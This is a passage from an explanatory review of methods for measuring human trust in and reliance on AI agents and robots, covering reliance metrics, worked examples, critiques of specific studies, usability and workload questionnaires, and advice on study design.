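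$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{times the user kept the right answer}}{\text{times the user was first right and the agent wrong}}$$

Suppose Ana and Ben each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with the same agent. Each is right 70 times before seeing its advice.

| First answer | Agent's advice | Decisions | Ana ends with the agent's answer | Ben ends with the agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
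| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Agreement** | | | 82% | 82% |
| **Relative AI reliance** | | | 14/20 = 70% | 11/20 = 55% |
| **Relative self-reliance** | | | 12/20 = 60% | 9/20 = 45% |
| **Final answers right** | | | 76% | 70% |

Ana and Ben agree with the agent equally often, and each switches in 22 of 40 disagreements. But Ana switches more often when the agent is right, so its advice helps her, while Ben gains nothing from it. Someone who switches at random with probability $s$ scores $s$ on the first measure and $1-s$ on the second, so the two scores add up to 100%. A total above 100%, like Ana's 130%, means the person can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

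This check changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

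People in the first group switched 30% of the time when the advice was right and 28% when it was wrong, so they mostly kept their own answer either way. The researchers took this group's high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two scores add up to 101.5%, and a total of 100% would mean that people switched equally often whether the advice was right or wrong. Keeping their own answer was reasonable, because the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was right only half the time. With explanations the total rose to 108%, a modest improvement that trust ratings would not have shown. The increase in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Each person's scores were also based on only about four decisions per measure, since most of the 16 reviews didn't meet the conditions for either one.

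Researchers need to report both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because a change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, compared with explanations that only showed which features mattered. A single overall score can hide this, because when an agent is usually right, people can improve their score simply by agreeing with it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but their effect on how often people followed the advice didn't differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

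Both measures leave out cases where the person and the agent start with the same answer, because researchers can't tell whom the person relied on. They also leave out cases where both start out wrong, even if the person then finds the right answer. In the trivia tournament, teams recovered this way in 5.5% of cases. Such recoveries may be among the most valuable results of working with an agent, so researchers should measure them separately.

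### When the right answer is what the user wants

A hotel review is either genuine or fake, but many choices have no outside standard of correctness. Suppose a user plans to book an Italian restaurant, the assistant suggests a Thai one, and the user switches. If the right answer is what the user first wanted, the user's first choice is never wrong, so relative AI reliance has no cases to count. If the right answer is what the user finally chose, every switch and every refusal counts as correct, and both measures are 100% however bad the advice is.

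Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have mostly developed these measures for tasks with fixed answers, and that the output of generative AI often has none. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar point about personal and moral advice, and cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. This is a particular problem for agents that learn preferences. A user may accept a vegetarian restaurant because it is nearby, when the assistant chose it because it wrongly inferred that the user is vegetarian. The acceptance counts as a success, but the error remains and may lead to a poor choice in the next booking.

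One partial solution is to assign people a goal, as in the building game, which gives an exact standard but excludes personal taste. Another is to record people's priorities beforehand, as Bhat and Shi did when they scored team performance. But a good suggestion may give someone a sound reason to change their mind, and researchers using this standard would count the change as a mistake. A third is to ask again a week later, showing both restaurants without saying which one the assistant suggested. If the user still prefers the Thai restaurant, the switch was probably a good one, although the assistant may have shaped their taste in the meantime.

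### Agreement can rise without trust

Agreement can be a misleading measure even when researchers only want to know how much people trust an agent. In the threat-search model that Bhat and colleagues use, a person with trust $t$ accepts advice with probability $t + (1-t)q$, where $q$ is the chance that they would have made the same choice unaided. An agent that learns its user's preferences will tend to raise $q$. With trust fixed at 0.4, the table shows how agreement changes with $q$ and how much trust a researcher would infer by assuming that $q$ had stayed at 0.5.

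| Chance of the same choice unaided ($q$) | Agreement | Trust the researcher would infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Trust appears to have more than doubled, although it hasn't changed. If researchers know $q$ and write $A$ for the rate of agreement, they can correct for this with

$$t = \frac{A-q}{1-q},$$

but the correction becomes unreliable when the agent predicts its user well. With $q = 0.9$, a person who accepts 47 of 50 suggestions has an estimated trust of 0.4. One acceptance fewer would lower the estimate to 0.2, and one more would raise it to 0.6. With $q = 0.5$, one acceptance changes the estimate by only 0.04.

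A better method is to record the person's own choice first and count only the decisions where it differs from the advice. In this model, the person switches in those cases with probability $t$, whatever $q$ is. But when $q$ is 0.9, only about five of 50 decisions are disagreements, so the study has to run longer or include some suggestions the person wouldn't have chosen. People may also defend a choice more firmly once they have stated it.

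The second threat-search experiment allows a rough estimate of this effect. People followed 7.4 more of the 40 recommendations from the robot that adopted their priorities than from the one that didn't learn, and they also trusted it more. If their average trust ratings equal $t$, the formula implies that $q$ rose from about 0.49 to 0.69. This better match then accounts for between 2.7 and 4.5 of the extra acceptances, depending on whether the calculation changes $q$ or $t$ first, and higher trust accounts for the rest.

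All of this depends on what people do when they don't trust an agent. Bhat and colleagues assume that they follow their own judgment. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) also considers people who do the opposite of what a distrusted robot advises. With such people, agreement would depend on trust alone, and the correction would introduce an error instead of removing one.

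### How far ratings and behaviour agree

Muir and Moray found a strong correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a later review of automation studies, found that the average correlation across people was quite low. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it.

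More recent studies of AI advice fall in between. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed the AI's advice, but at only 0.26 with how often they used its explanations. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in an AI's competence weakly predicted whether people changed their decision after talking to it (β = 0.21).

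People can rely more on a source they trust less. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of social barriers to asking a person. This isn't necessarily irrational, because a moderately trusted source that students can consult at midnight may be more useful than an expert they don't dare to bother.

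Of these studies, Heron and Lau's, in which people solved puzzles with a talking robot, comes closest to examining an agent that adapts to its user. It compared two trust scales with logs of each session. Puzzle performance didn't correlate significantly with the overall score on either scale. The number of responses that the robot classified as engaged correlated at 0.52 with the shortened Trust Perception Scale, but its correlation of 0.30 with the other scale wasn't significant. So whether a researcher found a link between engagement and trust could have depended on which scale they used.

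The evidence is tentative because the team tested many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons. The p-values also fit a sample of 24, the number of people who could hold a workable conversation, although the text gives the sample as 29. The responsive robot produced both more engagement and more trust, which could create a correlation even if the two were unrelated among people who had the same version. Engagement also differs from reliance, since someone can enjoy chatting with a robot and ignore its suggestions. The second puzzle would have allowed a more direct test of reliance, because the robot's help was optional.

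Some of the low correlations come from poor measurement. If the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.7, the observed one is about

$$0.7 \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of the ratings} \times \text{reliability of the behavioural measure}}.$$

If a questionnaire had a reliability of 0.67, like the two-item one in the previous section, and a behavioural score based on a few decisions had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be only 0.41. The recent results therefore don't rule out a fairly strong connection, but they mean that neither measure can replace the other. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. This is true almost by definition, because one rating can't show which pieces of advice a person accepted.

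### Measuring ease and effort

The System Usability Scale is one of two questionnaires that are especially common in studies of usability and workload. It has ten statements, rated from 1 to 5, which alternate between positive and negative. For a positive statement, researchers subtract 1 from the rating, and for a negative one, they subtract the rating from 5. They add up the ten results and multiply by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. Someone who gives every positive statement a 4 and every negative one a 2 gets 3 points on each, for a total of 30 and a score of 75. The score isn't a percentage, and 60 is below average. One statement is about whether the user had to learn a lot before getting started, but none is about how much they had to teach the system.

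The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly people think they performed. People rate each from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also compare the six in pairs and choose which one in each pair contributed more to their workload. A factor's weight is the number of times the person picks it across the 15 pairs.

| | Rating | Weight |
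|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 |
| Frustration | 40 | 3 |
| Time pressure | 50 | 2 |
| Poor performance | 30 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The weighted score is 840/15 = 56, and the plain average is 43. Many researchers use the plain average because it is quicker, so readers need to know which version a study used. The separate ratings are often more informative than the combined score, since a learning agent may reduce effort while its mistakes increase frustration.

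Workload can also affect reliance. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, had 233 people check complex claims with an AI. When the researchers asked people to reflect on how useful each supporting document was, both performance and reliance got worse. The researchers think the extra step demanded too much mental effort. Asking users to review everything an agent has learned could have the same effect.

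Counts of user actions give a more direct measure of what the agent saves. In the building game, the helper saved the simulated player 21% of its actions. These counts should include corrections and answers to the agent's questions, though they still treat a click and a difficult decision as equal. Time is also useful to measure. If teaching an assistant takes 30 minutes and saves two minutes per task, the user breaks even after 15 tasks. A study of only ten tasks would show a loss of ten minutes, or a gain of 20 if it left out the teaching time.

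Fluency is how smoothly a person and an agent coordinate. Researchers often measure how long each waits for the other, how long both work at once, and the delay between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's. If a person waits for 20 seconds of a 100-second assembly task and the robot waits for a different 30, both work at once for the remaining 50. Fluency is only meaningful alongside the quality of the result, because a robot that builds one wrong wall while its partner takes down the previous one would score perfectly on these measures.

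### What a sound study needs

People get better at a task with practice, so improvement over time doesn't prove that the agent has learned. Suppose people need ten minutes for a task in their first session with a learning agent and six in their last. If another group goes from ten minutes to eight with an agent that doesn't learn, practice probably accounts for two of the four minutes saved, and the agent's learning for the other two. The non-learning agent needs good default settings, since the threat-search experiments suggest that a poor default can make learning look more valuable than it is. The pretend learner described earlier would control for placebo effects. Researchers could also give some people an agent that had learned from someone else, to test whether the benefit depends on learning from the person who uses it.

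If everyone tries the learning agent last, it benefits from their practice with the others. Researchers can counterbalance the order, which for three agents means assigning equal numbers of people to each of the six possible orders. This evens out the effects of practice, but people still judge each agent by contrast with the others. What they learn from teaching one agent may also help them teach the next. Giving each person only one agent avoids both problems but requires more people. If a person's ratings of two agents would correlate at 0.5, comparing separate groups takes about four times as many people in total.

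Repeated sessions matter because both the agent and its user change. Raees and Papangelis found that experiments mostly measured reliance in single encounters. In the trivia tournament, the share of wrong answers on the collaborative questions fell from 28% to 18% over several rounds. Practice may explain part of that drop, but a study of the first round alone would have missed it.

Stakes are harder to arrange. Trivia players care about winning, but many participants in online experiments risk a few cents on a task they will never do again. Participants were laypeople or crowd workers in 20 of the review's 22 experiments, and about a third of the experiments used a simulated AI. Researchers can let people use an agent on work they need to finish, with a way to undo its actions, since it would be unethical to let the agent send a damaging email.

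Real use also gives different results from videos and written logs. In the table-clearing experiments, the robot that accounted for trust reduced interventions for the wine glass more than twice as much when people worked beside a real arm as when they watched videos. The two groups differed in other ways, so the setting may not explain the whole difference, but a difference this large makes it risky to predict behaviour in real use from videos.

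A study of an email assistant could meet most of these requirements by running for six weeks in people's own accounts. Half the participants would get an assistant that learns, and the rest would get a good fixed version. On a random tenth of emails, participants would say how they wanted to reply before seeing the draft, so researchers could distinguish switching to the assistant's reply from already wanting the same one. Researchers would log which drafts people opened, edited or sent unread, and ask for a short trust rating each week to see whether opinions changed along with behaviour. The extra questions would make both assistants somewhat more tiresome than in ordinary use, so the study would probably underestimate their usability.
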